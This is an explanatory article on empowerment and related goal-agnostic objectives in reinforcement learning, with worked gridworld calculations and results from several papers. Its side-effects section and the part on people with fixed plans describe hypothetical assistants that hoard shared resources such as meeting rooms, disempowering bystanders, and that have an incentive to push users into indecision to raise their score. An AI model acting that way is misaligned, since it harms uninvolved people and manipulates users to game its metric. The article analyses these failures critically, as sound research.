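# Side effects of goal-agnostic objectives such as empowerment in reinforcement learning

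## Objectives that name no task, and what counts as a side effect

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number that a designer attaches to results, such as winning a game or delivering a parcel. Some researchers instead base the reward on a goal-agnostic objective, which they can calculate without reference to any particular task or goal. The best known is empowerment, a measure of how far an agent's actions can determine what happens next. Researchers use it to drive an agent's own behaviour and to train assistants for people whose goals the assistant does not know. Besides the task, such an objective leaves out most other things that an agent may change along the way.

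### A five-by-five grid

A gridworld is a floor of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Sutton and Barto (2018) use one with five rows and five columns in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, and *Gridworld*, an online simulation of their example, lists the rules. The agent can go north, south, east or west. If a move would take it off the edge, it stays where it is and loses one point. From one cell in the top row, any action earns ten points and moves the agent to the bottom row, directly below. From another cell in the top row, any action earns five points and moves the agent to a different cell. Every other move earns nothing.

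The state is the full description of the situation at one moment, which here is just the cell the agent occupies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent learns by changing its policy in response to the rewards that follow. It tries to maximize the discounted sum of its rewards, in which a reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γ^*k*, with γ between 0 and 1. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent starts on the ten-point cell. It collects 10 at once, walks four cells north to get back, and collects 10 again five steps after the first reward. At the start, that second reward has a discounted value of 10 × 0.9^5, or about 5.9. If the agent repeats the loop forever, the total is 10 / (1 − 0.9^5), or about 24.4. With γ = 0.5, the total is only about 10.3, nearly all of it from the first reward.

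The grid's layout is where things are, including the edges, the special cells, the agent's starting point and, in other gridworlds, walls, boxes and other agents. Its dynamics are the rules that determine what each action does. Moving the ten-point cell to the middle of the grid would change the layout, while letting the agent walk off that cell in whichever direction it chose would change only the dynamics.

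### Reasons to leave the task out

The designer of this grid needs only four reward values, but few real tasks can be specified so simply. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), objected that designers have to build and adjust reward functions afresh for each system and task. This is harder when the reward must represent what a person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) notes that people may not know their own goals, may change them, or may pursue them poorly, and that even a slightly wrong reward can lead an assistant to do direct harm.

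The usual approach is goal inference, in which the assistant estimates a person's goal from their behaviour and acts to bring it about, but the estimate can be wrong. *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that operates several doors. If the person is heading for one door and the robot infers another, it helps with the wrong door. An assistant that aimed to widen the person's choice of doors would not have to guess which one they wanted.

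An agent may also have to act before anyone has given it a task. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, wanted an incentive that would produce sensible behaviour in that situation. "Intrinsic motivation" is a term from psychology for doing something for its own sake. In machine learning, it covers rewards that an agent can compute from its own observations and its own model of the world. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, ask where an agent should go if it knows that a task is coming but not which one. They give the example of a hiker on a mountain, for whom the peak is a good place to wait for a destination because many trails lead down from it.

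A designer who leaves out the task still has to make some of the same judgements that go into a task reward. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, without any reward from the game, but they had to decide which variables the agent should seek control over. They chose the contents of its inventory, because an agent that sought control over its own health could score well by learning a skill that lowers it.

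### Measuring control in bits

Goal-agnostic objectives of this family rest on two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone observes it. If X takes the value *x* with probability p(*x*), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(*x*) log₂ p(*x*),

and the unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one toss of a fair coin. An agent that picks one of four directions with equal probability has an action entropy of 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which direction it picked. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average once someone has observed another variable, Y. Mutual information is the difference:

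I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much you learn about one variable by knowing the other, and it is the same in both directions.

Suppose an onlooker knows where the agent started on the five-by-five grid and sees where it ended up, but does not see the move. From the centre, the four actions lead to four different cells, so the onlooker can work out the action exactly, and the mutual information between action and next state is the full 2 bits. From a corner, two of the actions run into the edge and leave the agent where it was. Half the time, then, the onlooker cannot tell which of two moves the agent tried, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The other half of the time there is none, so the average uncertainty is 0.5 bits and the mutual information is 1.5 bits. From the ten-point cell, all four actions end in the same place, so the onlooker learns nothing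 about the action and the mutual information is zero.

Suppose a designer removed the points and rewarded the agent with this number instead. Every cell scores 2 bits except the four corners, which score 1.5, and the two special cells, which score zero. The agent would then have a reason to avoid the two cells that the original task rewarded. This incentive depends heavily on the horizon, which is how many steps ahead one looks at the future state. Over two randomly chosen moves, the centre scores 3 bits and the ten-point cell scores 2, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 bits to 1.

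### From animal drives to assistants

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv drew on biology in *Empowerment* (2005). They argued that when a bacterium moves towards sugar, a chimpanzee competes for status or a person saves money, each gains more options for what to do next. Sugar gives the bacterium time to reach other places, and status gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates. Players of the board game Othello had similarly noticed that it generally helps to have more legal moves. The researchers proposed to measure these options directly with empowerment, which they defined as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about what it will later perceive.

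They summarized the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". This was a rule of thumb for an agent that does not know what to do, a much more modest proposal than having an agent pursue options and nothing else. Several later systems drop the "everything else being equal" condition and train on empowerment alone, which causes much of the trouble with side effects.

One line of work keeps the original setup, in which an agent raises its own empowerment. For most of two decades, researchers studied this in small worlds where they could calculate empowerment exactly or nearly so. Ji and colleagues trained agents in Crafter, a far larger world with 1,345 numbers in each observation and 17 possible actions. Early in training, these agents learned to make and use tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear, although nothing in their objective referred to tools,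 houses or enemies. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the measure to groups of agents, including a simulated flock.

The other line of work uses a person's empowerment as the objective, rather than the agent's own. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) developed their 2014 suggestion that a robot choose actions that keep a person's empowerment high. In one of their simulations, a laser beam bars the person's way but does not harm the robot. The robot's highest-scoring positions are those where its body blocks the beam, but only while the person is close enough to walk through. Du and colleagues then tested a simplified version with real users, who had to land a simulated spacecraft. More recently, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied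 the idea to language models that help people write code. The assistant fills in predictable text and leaves the design decisions to the person, without trying to infer what the person wants to build.

Below, the assistant is the learning agent trained to help, the user is the person it is supposed to help, and a bystander is anyone else who acts in the same environment.

### What counts as a side effect

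Research on side effects has mostly dealt with agents that damage something while completing a task. According to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), that literature typically looks at passive parts of the environment, such as objects that an agent breaks or puts out of reach. Goal-agnostic objectives need a wider definition because the task itself is among the things they do not count. Here, a side effect is a change that the objective does not count and that matters to someone. The change has to matter to someone because an agent's objective ignores nearly everything that happens in its environment, and most of that is of no consequence to anybody.

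Three kinds of side effect come up in this research, and they differ in who bears the loss.

An agent that pursues its own empowerment may neglect a task that its owner cares about. In the grid example, the agent stays among cells where its moves make a difference and never collects the ten points. Klyubin and colleagues described a version of this in 2005, using a hypothetical animal, apparently without regarding it as a fault. Their animal lives in total darkness and can produce a flash that its own eyes can detect. If evolution selected for empowerment, it would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing was of any use. Empowerment has no term for whether what the animal controls is worth controlling. Whether this hurts task performance in practice depends on how often states that offer control also make useful tasks easy, which can't be determined from a definition.

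When the agent is an assistant, the user may be the one who loses out, by receiving options they do not need. An example from Du and colleagues, in which a robot opens doors for a person, shows that the empowerment measure only partly prevents this. One door is too small for the person to pass through and another leads to a place that a different door already reaches, so opening either adds nothing to the person's empowerment and the robot has no reason to do it. Two useful doors remain, and the robot opens both because each raises the score, although the person wants to go through only one. The unneeded open door is a mild harm, but the harm becomes serious if the assistant spends its time on that door while the person waits at the other. Du and colleagues report that this kind of help can get people to their goals more slowly than correct goal inference would.

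Bystanders can lose options. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps its manager's calendar flexible by repeatedly reserving scarce meeting rooms, until the rest of the team can no longer arrange their own work. This can happen even if the assistant doesn't know these colleagues exist. Salge and Polani identified the underlying problem in 2017, observing that control over a shared variable is limited, so if one party has all of it, the other has none. They were worried about robots taking control away from people. Yang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two people, only one of whom has an assistant, and call the result bystander disempowerment. This seems the most troubling of the three side effects. An owner can switch off an agent that neglects its task, and a user given too many options can complain to the assistant's developers, but a bystander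 never agreed to the assistant's presence and may not know why the rooms are always full.

Early evidence suggests that the environment does much to determine how an agent treats what its objective leaves out. Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an unbounded grid, where it could reach 61 different cells within five steps, for an empowerment of 5.93 bits. They then added a box. When the box was fixed, empowerment fell near it, to as little as 5.86 bits, because the box cut off some of the cells. When the agent could push the box, empowerment rose near it, to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could control the box's position as well as its own. The layout and the calculation were the same in both cases. An agent trained to raise its empowerment would therefore avoid the fixed box and seek out the pushable one, and if the box mattered to somebody, that difference in dynamics would determine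 whether the agent disturbed it. The objective matters too. When Yang and colleagues held their layouts fixed and changed only what the assistant was trying to maximise, the share of layouts in which the bystander lost out changed greatly.

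## How empowerment and related measures are defined and calculated

In a corner of the five-by-five grid, four equally likely moves carry 1.5 bits of information about the next cell. If the agent tried the two moves that are blocked by walls less often, so that it ended up in each of the three possible next cells a third of the time, its actions would carry log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Empowerment in its original sense is this higher number, the most information the actions could carry. Many later papers calculate the lower number, or a quantity that takes even less computation. The choice hardly matters in the corner of an empty grid, but elsewhere it can change which states score highest.

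Suppose a robot has five actions (north, south, east, west and staying put) and a horizon of one step. In an open cell, each action has a different result. In a dead end, one action leads out and the other four leave the robot where it is. A third cell, the throwing cell, throws the robot into one of the eight surrounding cells at random, whichever action it picks.

### Potential empowerment

The original definition, which Ji and colleagues call potential empowerment in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, is

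Pot(*s*) = max I(A₁…Aₙ ; Sₙ | S₀ = *s*).

Here *s* is the current state, A₁…Aₙ is a sequence of *n* actions, and Sₙ is the state *n* steps later, at the horizon. The maximum is over all probability distributions on these action sequences. Information theorists call this maximum a channel capacity. It is the most information the agent's actions can transmit through the environment, which may be noisy.

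If the dynamics are deterministic, potential empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, as Salge and colleagues point out, because the best the agent can do is make every reachable state equally likely. In Klyubin and colleagues' grid, 61 reachable cells therefore gave 5.93 bits. The open cell has five possible results, so it scores log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The dead end has two and scores 1 bit. This formula does not apply to the throwing cell, where the result is random. Every action there leads to the same eight outcomes with the same probabilities, so the choice of action gives no information about the outcome and the score is zero.

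The probabilities that achieve the maximum are only used to score the state. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, stress that these probabilities do not model what a person will do. The probabilities also do not model what an agent that seeks its own empowerment will do. It may move to the open cell because it could go anywhere from there, and then stay put.

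With noisy dynamics, the standard way to find the maximum is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe in detail. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. For each sequence *a*, it then calculates how much the results of *a* differ from the average result:

d(*a*) = Σ p(*s′*|*a*) log₂ [p(*s′*|*a*) / p(*s′*)],

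where the sum runs over the possible final states *s′*. It multiplies the probability of *a* by 2^d(*a*), rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one, and repeats until the score stops changing.

In the dead end, each of the five actions starts with probability 0.2. The four useless actions all produce the same result, which has probability 0.8, so the algorithm divides each of their probabilities by 0.8 to get a weight of 0.25. The exit's result has probability 0.2, so its weight is 0.2/0.2 = 1. After rescaling, the exit has probability 0.5 and each useless action has 0.125, which gives the full score of 1 bit. One round is enough here because each action has only one possible result. Noisy dynamics usually take more rounds.

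### Effective empowerment

Effective empowerment drops the maximization and takes the actions as some given policy π chooses them:

Eff(*s*, π) = I(A₁…Aₙ ; Sₙ | S₀ = *s*), with π choosing the actions.

Effective empowerment can equal potential empowerment but never exceed it, if the horizon and everyone else's behaviour are the same in both calculations. If the robot picks its five actions with equal probability, the open cell still scores 2.32 bits and the throwing cell still scores zero. But in the dead end, the robot leaves only one time in five. A result with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so effective empowerment there is 0.72 bits, compared with a potential empowerment of 1 bit.

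Jung and colleagues use a more extreme dead end to argue that equal probabilities are a poor choice. Their agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. With equal probabilities, the mutual information is about 0.05 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.) The capacity is 0.69 nats, which is exactly 1 bit, because the agent has two distinct choices. An agent that decided where to go using the mutual information calculated with equal probabilities would treat this state as almost worthless.

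The gap can also widen with the horizon. In another of their examples, an agent has two actions and three states, one of which is a trap that it can never leave. From a state next to the trap, the capacity corresponds to two distinguishable outcomes at every horizon from one step to five. When all action sequences are equally probable, the number of distinguishable outcomes falls from 2 at one step (1 bit) to 1.14 at five (about 0.19 bits), because most of the 32 possible five-step sequences end in the trap.

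Papers use the word "empowerment" for different quantities. Klyubin, Salge, Jung, Du and their colleagues all define it as the maximum. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* and Yang and colleagues use effective empowerment to train assistants. Yang and colleagues say that Du and colleagues used it too, but Du and colleagues' formula contains the maximization. The confusion is understandable, because Du and colleagues counted the final states or measured their spread instead of carrying out the maximization directly.

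Even the effective versions differ in the actions and time horizons they use. Yang and colleagues define theirs over a whole sequence of actions and a fixed horizon. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses only the person's current action and the state after a random number of steps. Smaller numbers are more likely, and a discount factor γ sets the average, which is about ten steps for γ = 0.9.

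The original definition of empowerment is open-loop, meaning that the agent commits to the whole action sequence at the start. Closed-loop versions let the agent react to events as they happen. Suppose a coin toss puts the robot in one of two rooms. In one room, north leads to the kitchen and south to the garden, and in the other it is the reverse. If the robot has to choose a direction before the toss, it has no influence over where it ends up, so its open-loop empowerment over the final location is zero. If it can look around first, it can reach either place at will, so its closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who compare empowerment with a measure of power based on attaining goals, use a closed-loop version that also counts every state along the way. Their value is therefore at least as large as the open-loop one, but it never exceeds *n* times the logarithm of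 the number of actions.

### Cheaper substitutes

Du and colleagues needed an objective they could compute fast enough to train an assistant while a person was using it. Their substitute for empowerment, the AvE proxy, simulates many runs from the current state and takes the variance of the final states. Counting distinct final states would work in a world of discrete cells, but in a continuous world hardly any two runs end in exactly the same state, so the count would be close to the number of runs whatever the starting state.

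Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, had a different reason to avoid empowerment. To calculate another agent's empowerment, an assistant has to know which actions that agent could take, and needs a simulator to try them out. They wanted an assistant that could learn by watching alone. They propose three measures of what they call choice:

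- Discrete choice is the number of states that the other agent can reach within *n* steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of its state *n* steps later, H(Sₙ | S₀ = *s*).
- Immediate choice is the entropy of its next action. It equals entropic choice over one step if every action has a different and certain result.

When an assistant is present, the state includes the assistant's position, so the assistant could raise the entropy just by moving around. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore calculate entropic choice conditional on the assistant's actions, so that variety in those actions doesn't count toward the measure.

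They also derive the link to effective empowerment. If the same policy chooses the actions in both calculations, then

Eff(*s*, π) = H(Sₙ | S₀ = *s*) − H(Sₙ | A₁…Aₙ, S₀ = *s*).

The first term is entropic choice. The second is the uncertainty about the result that remains once the actions are known, or noise. Without noise, effective empowerment equals entropic choice. Franzmeyer and colleagues say that empowerment equals entropic choice in this case, but this is true only of effective empowerment. The dead end has no noise, yet its entropic choice is 0.72 bits and its potential empowerment is 1 bit.

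The table gives every measure for the three cells. For all of them except potential empowerment, the robot picks each action with equal probability. The variance is the sum of the variances of the two coordinates, with cells one unit wide.

| Measure | Open cell | Dead end | Throwing cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential empowerment | 2.32 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| Effective empowerment | 2.32 bits | 0.72 bits | 0 |
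| Discrete choice | 5 states | 2 states | 8 states |
| Entropic choice | 2.32 bits | 0.72 bits | 3 bits |
| Immediate choice | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Variance of final positions | 0.8 | 0.16 | 1.5 |

Immediate choice gives all three cells the same score because it depends only on the actions, and the assumption behind it fails in two of the cells. The other measures all rank the open cell above the dead end, so in a world without chance, the choice among them would matter little here. The throwing cell ranks last on both kinds of empowerment but first on discrete choice, entropic choice and variance. An assistant that maximized its user's entropic choice would therefore have a reason to push the user onto the throwing cell, while one that maximized the user's empowerment would have a reason to keep them off it. Since the throwing cell could have the same position and neighbours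 as the open cell, the disagreement comes from the dynamics rather than the layout.

Milder noise has a smaller effect. Suppose the floor of the open cell is slippery, so that one time in five the robot performs a random one of its five actions. It still ends up in each of the five cells equally often, so discrete choice, entropic choice and variance stay the same, but empowerment drops from 2.32 bits to 1.37. This would matter less if the whole floor were equally slippery, because subtracting the same noise everywhere leaves the ranking of states by entropic choice unchanged. A patch of ice in an otherwise dry room would make the noise uneven, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that their variance proxy relies on noise being uniform and small compared with the effects of the actions.

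Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes empowerment as a combination of variety and controllability, which correspond to the two terms in the formula above. Some objectives deliberately leave out controllability. One that he discusses, the Maximum Occupancy Principle, rewards an agent for the entropy of its actions plus the entropy of what happens after each action, so noise raises the score. With equal weights on the two entropies, one step in the throwing cell would earn 2.32 + 3 = 5.32 bits, and one step in the open cell would earn 2.32 bits.

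### When a person has a plan

Suppose a person in the open cell knows exactly where to go and is certain to move east. Their action has no entropy, so it carries no information, and their effective empowerment is zero, although their potential empowerment is still 2.32 bits. The same is true over longer horizons for anyone who follows a fixed plan, however much they could do if they changed their mind. A little hesitation raises effective empowerment only slightly. Someone who goes east 96% of the time and picks each of the other four actions 1% of the time has about 0.32 bits.

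The result also depends on what the state includes. Suppose a person's goal is equally likely to lie in any of four directions and they always walk straight towards it. An onlooker who does not know the goal measures 2 bits of influence. If the state includes the goal, as it does in Yang and colleagues' formal setup, the measured influence falls to zero because the goal already determines the action.

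*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* treats effective empowerment's dependence on actual behaviour as an advantage. An assistant can estimate effective empowerment from observed behaviour and focus on futures that the person's own conduct makes likely, rather than options they would never use. This works only if the person's behaviour varies. In principle, it also gives the assistant an incentive to steer the person into situations where they find it hard to decide, since this could raise the score.

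Other estimators avoid zeros by simulating a person who acts at random. Yang and colleagues especially need to do this because the simulated people in their experiments follow a path-planning algorithm. For each possible first move, their estimator simulates many runs in which the person makes that move and then acts at random, while everyone else acts at random from the start. The estimator records where the person is after three steps and calculates the mutual information between the first move and the final position, giving each first move equal weight.

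This differs from the definition, which covers the whole sequence of moves. On an empty grid without edges, with the five actions above, a person can reach 25 cells in three steps, so potential empowerment is 4.64 bits. Choosing all three moves at random gives an effective empowerment of 4.25 bits. The mutual information between the first move and the final cell is only 0.71 bits, because the later random moves obscure the first move's effect. The simulated runs also replace the assistant's learned policy with random actions, so that policy affects the estimate only through the states it brings about. Under the formal definition, empowerment also depends on how the assistant will behave from then on.

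Assuming random action gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on effective empowerment, although Yang and colleagues state in the November 2025 version of their paper that it gives a lower bound. The person walking east has an effective empowerment of zero, but random action gives 2.32 bits. Someone in the dead end who leaves half the time has an effective empowerment of 1 bit, compared with 0.72 for random action.

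Empowerment calculated from random actions is a lower bound on potential empowerment, because random action is one of the policies over which the maximum is taken. Considering only the first move and the person's position can lower the value further but never raise it. The bound holds only if other agents behave the same way in both calculations and the number of simulated runs is large. With few runs, chance differences between the results of different actions are counted as control. In the throwing cell, 100 runs for each of the five actions would give an average estimate of about 0.04 bits, when the true value is zero. This error is small, but it grows with fewer runs or more possible states.

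### Estimates for larger problems

An agent with five actions and a horizon of ten steps has almost ten million possible action sequences. In the version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm that Jung and colleagues use, the number of operations in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences. The agent also has to repeat the calculation for every state it might move to. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) concludes that this is too slow for a robot that has to calculate empowerment while operating.

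When states are continuous and there is no noise, any two actions that lead to even slightly different positions count as perfectly distinguishable, so nearly every state gets the maximum score. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to their simulations, which in effect limits how finely the agent can act or perceive. The scores then depend partly on how much noise the researcher adds.

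In deterministic environments, random sampling can help estimate empowerment. Salge and colleagues sample action sequences at random and count the distinct states they reach. If a random sequence reaches a given state with probability *p*, then *m* samples will reach it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. If ten states are equally likely, 50 samples will find practically all of them. If one state has a probability of 91% and the other nine have 1% each, 100 samples will find fewer than seven of the ten on average. The estimate approaches potential empowerment from below, and it takes longest when random sequences rarely reach the agent's best options.

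For noisy or very large problems, most recent methods train a neural network to supply a lower bound. The variational approach starts from the symmetry of mutual information. Instead of asking how well the actions predict the result, it asks how well the result identifies the action. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the derivation for a single step. A model q learns to guess which action took the agent from *s* to *s′*, and the agent receives the reward

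r = log₂ q(*a*|*s*,*s′*) − log₂ π(*a*|*s*).

This is positive when the result makes the action easier to guess than it was beforehand. Its average satisfies

average of r ≤ Eff(*s*, π) ≤ Pot(*s*).

The first gap is zero if the model's predictions are as accurate as possible, and the second is zero if the policy π achieves the maximum.

In the dead end with equally likely actions, a well-trained model gives the exit action a probability of 1 whenever the robot leaves, so the reward is log₂ (1/0.2), or 2.32 bits. If the robot is still there, the model gives each of the four useless actions a probability of 0.25, and the reward is log₂ (0.25/0.2), or 0.32 bits. The average is 0.72 bits, the correct effective value. An untrained model that always gives every action a probability of 0.2 would yield a reward of zero. Belikov points out that guessing the action is usually easier than predicting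 the result. On a grid, only one action can explain a move from one cell to another, whereas several cells might come next.

Contrastive methods train the network to pick out the action the agent took from a list of candidates, given a later state, by scoring that action highest. The ratio between its score and the average score yields an estimate of mutual information. With *K* candidates, the standard estimate can't exceed log₂ *K* bits, so measuring large amounts of control requires many candidates. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* estimates a person's effective empowerment this way, using records of their actions and the states that followed.

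Potential empowerment is still difficult to calculate because it requires a search for the best way of choosing actions. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues handle this by letting the agent learn skills and using them to estimate how much control a state offers. A skill is a policy with a label *z*, so one network can hold many skills and switch between them when the label changes. Training rewards the skills for leading to states from which a contrastive classifier can tell which label was in use. If the skills that start from a state lead to clearly different futures, that state must offer a lot of control. The information between label and future is a closed-loop effective empowerment, so it is a lower bound on the closed-loop potential empowerment of the starting state.

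A second policy receives this estimate as its reward and learns to go where the skills work best. In each training episode, the agent first follows the second policy to some state, then carries out a randomly chosen skill from there. The two policies depend on each other, since the skills improve only in places the agent visits. Earlier neural-network methods used open-loop action sequences instead. According to Ji and colleagues, at least one of these needed data covering the possible sequences in states with high empowerment, which becomes harder to collect as the world gets larger.

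The bound relies on a classifier that accounts for the state where the skill began. In their continuous tests, Ji and colleagues found that such a classifier overfitted to the starting state, and they got better results from one that compares a current state with a later one. The practical estimate therefore only approximates the bound. A low score may mean either that the state offers little control or that the agent has not yet learned the skills to exercise it.

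## When having many options helps with a later task, and when it does not

Empowerment measures how much control a state offers, but that control may not be useful once a task arrives. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – An Introduction*, proposed that it generally would be. They give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they had no bottle to open and had not imagined how their lives might go in each case. They think people have this preference, and also prefer to be rich, healthy and free, because it leaves them prepared for more. Their AI Empowerment Hypothesis is that an agent motivated by empowerment will behave in ways "beneficial for a range of goal-oriented behaviour".

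Jung and colleagues make the same point with the example of a goalkeeper, who stands in the middle of the goal before a penalty kick because the ball could go either way. They also calculated empowerment for a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger from one of four places on a five-by-five grid and deliver them to another. Empowerment over three steps was higher than usual around the waiting passenger and, after the pick-up, around the destination. The taxi needs to visit both places to complete its task, although the calculation used only the rules of the simulation and no reward.

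This match is weaker evidence than it looks. Besides moving, the taxi can only pick up and drop off, and these actions work only where the task requires them, so the taxi had little else to control. A delivery also ends the round and returns the taxi to the centre of the grid, which raises empowerment at the destination for a reason unrelated to the passenger.

Salge and colleagues acknowledged one clear exception to their hypothesis. An agent that maximizes empowerment will not seek out a desired state that has low empowerment. They left open the question of when empowerment would help with a task specified later.

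### Two places to wait

Suppose an agent has to wait at one of two places, A or B, until someone tells it which of 16 cells to go to. It can reach eight of the cells from A and two of the others from B. Every move works as intended, so the agent's empowerment is 3 bits at A and 1 bit at B. If the goal is equally likely to be any of the cells, the agent can reach it half the time from A and one time in eight from B. Having more options helps in this case because each extra bit of empowerment doubles the number of reachable cells, and so doubles the chance of success.

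The effect of having many options is harder to determine when actions are unreliable, or when a task rewards many states differently instead of naming one goal. Ji and colleagues studied these cases in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. They use the closed-loop version of potential empowerment, in which the agent chooses among skills, and a random horizon whose average length depends on γ.

Each policy that the agent could follow from its current state *s* produces a probability distribution over future states. If P(*s*) is the set of all these distributions, the first theorem is

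Pot(*s*) = min_q max_p D(p‖q), with p in P(*s*).

Here q is any distribution over states, and D(p‖q) = Σ p(*x*) log₂ [p(*x*)/q(*x*)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from q.

The formula can be read as a game in which an onlooker publishes a forecast, q, of where the agent will end up, and the agent then picks the policy whose outcome distribution diverges most from q. The onlooker's best forecast is the centre of the set of reachable distributions, and potential empowerment is the set's radius, the distance from the centre to the farthest reachable distribution. At A, the best forecast gives each of the eight cells a probability of 1/8, and the divergence is log₂ 8 = 3 bits whichever cell the agent chooses. Any other forecast would give some cell less than 1/8, and the agent could go there to make the divergence larger. At B, the radius is 1 bit.

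Ji and colleagues call states with a large radius "central", though these states need not be in the physical centre. In one of their gridworlds, a key at the top of a hallway opens closed cells. An agent trained to seek potential empowerment started at the bottom of the hallway, fetched the key and only then went to the middle of the grid. In another gridworld, a wall divides an eight-by-eight grid into two rooms, with a doorway at one end of the wall. When the agent looked about one step ahead on average (γ = 0.5), the middles of the rooms scored highest. When it looked about 19 steps ahead (γ = 0.95), the high scores were at the doorway instead.

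A second result helps explain the doorway. Suppose the agent makes repeated attempts from the same state, each lasting a random number of steps, until one ends in a particular target state. If it draws a new skill at random for every attempt, it needs 1/p(target) attempts on average. If it always uses the same skill *z*, it needs 1/p(target|*z*). Potential empowerment is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first number to the second, for the best set of skills. From A, random choices take eight attempts on average to hit a given cell and the right skill takes one, so potential empowerment is again log₂ 8 = 3 bits. At a doorway, the choice between left and right largely determines which room the agent ends up in, so sticking to one choice saves many attempts.

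This "hitting time" counts attempts rather than steps. The average also covers only the targets that the skills reach, weighted by how often they reach them. A place that no skill reaches therefore adds nothing to the score, even if someone wants the agent to go there.

### A guaranteed gain from an unknown reward

To connect empowerment to tasks, Ji and colleagues suppose that the agent reaches a state, learns what the reward is and then picks the skill with the highest expected reward. Before that, the agent knows nothing about the reward. They represent this by drawing each state's reward independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. With their standard settings, the variance is the same everywhere and equals the number of states. If J(*s*) is the reward that the chosen skill earns on average, then

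J(*s*) ≥ I(Z;S₊) / (*c*√(2π)), with *c* ≈ 0.8,

where I(Z;S₊) is the mutual information, in nats, between the skill and the future state. The right-hand side is about half the information in nats, or a third of it in bits. With the best set of skills, the information equals potential empowerment, so a highly empowered state guarantees a certain gain.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that J must be large if the skills lead to very different mixes of states. An agent that can choose its skill does at least as well as one that must choose between a particular skill and a random one. The difference in reward between those two skills is normally distributed, and it tends to be larger when the particular skill leads to an unusual mix of states. The second step shows that the skills must lead to very different mixes of states if the mutual information is large.

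In the example with 16 cells, leaving out the waiting places, the rewards have a standard deviation of 4. The best of eight rewards averages 5.7, and the best of two averages 2.3. An agent with only one place to go would average zero, because its reward is as likely to be negative as positive. The theorem's lower bounds are only 1.0 from A and 0.34 from B, which are correct but greatly understate the value of having a choice. Ji and colleagues found in small test environments that the bound gets closer to the true value as the agent's control becomes more reliable, and further from it as the number of destinations grows.

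Because the theorem gives only a minimum, a state with more empowerment can still be worse for an unknown reward. Suppose one state has two skills, each certain to reach its own target. Another state has three skills, each of which reaches its own target 80% of the time and each of the other two targets 10% of the time. The first state has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.66. If all the rewards have the same spread, the agent earns 0.56 standard deviations on average from the first state and 0.59 from the second, because an unreliable choice among three rewards is worth slightly more here than a reliable choice between two. Ji and colleagues' example uses a success rate of 77% and gives the rewards at the second state a larger spread. With equal spreads, a 77% success rate would leave the first state slightly ahead.

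Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested how common such reversals are in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five possible outcomes. They treated each outcome as a goal that a person might have, and ranked the states by empowerment and by a measure that rises with the person's average chance of attaining the goal. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.58, so the two rankings agreed on about 79% of pairs of states. This is good agreement for a measure that uses no information about goals, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that the test favoured agreement, because every outcome the person could control was a possible goal.

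### Options that hardly differ

Suppose a robot can reliably place a pointer in any of 1,024 positions, all within one millimetre of each other. Its empowerment over the pointer's position is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. If the reward changes by no more than one point per metre, the best and worst positions differ by at most a thousandth of a point. Another robot, which can only choose between two positions ten metres apart, has 1 bit of empowerment but could gain up to ten points by choosing well.

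Ji and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any region with infinitely many states, however small, they can construct an environment in which *K* skills lead to *K* different places inside it. The mutual information is γ log *K*, where γ accounts for the chance that the agent has not yet left its starting point. If the region has radius ε and the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε. In a continuous space, *K* has no upper limit, so empowerment can grow without bound while the gain from choosing the best skill stays arbitrarily small.

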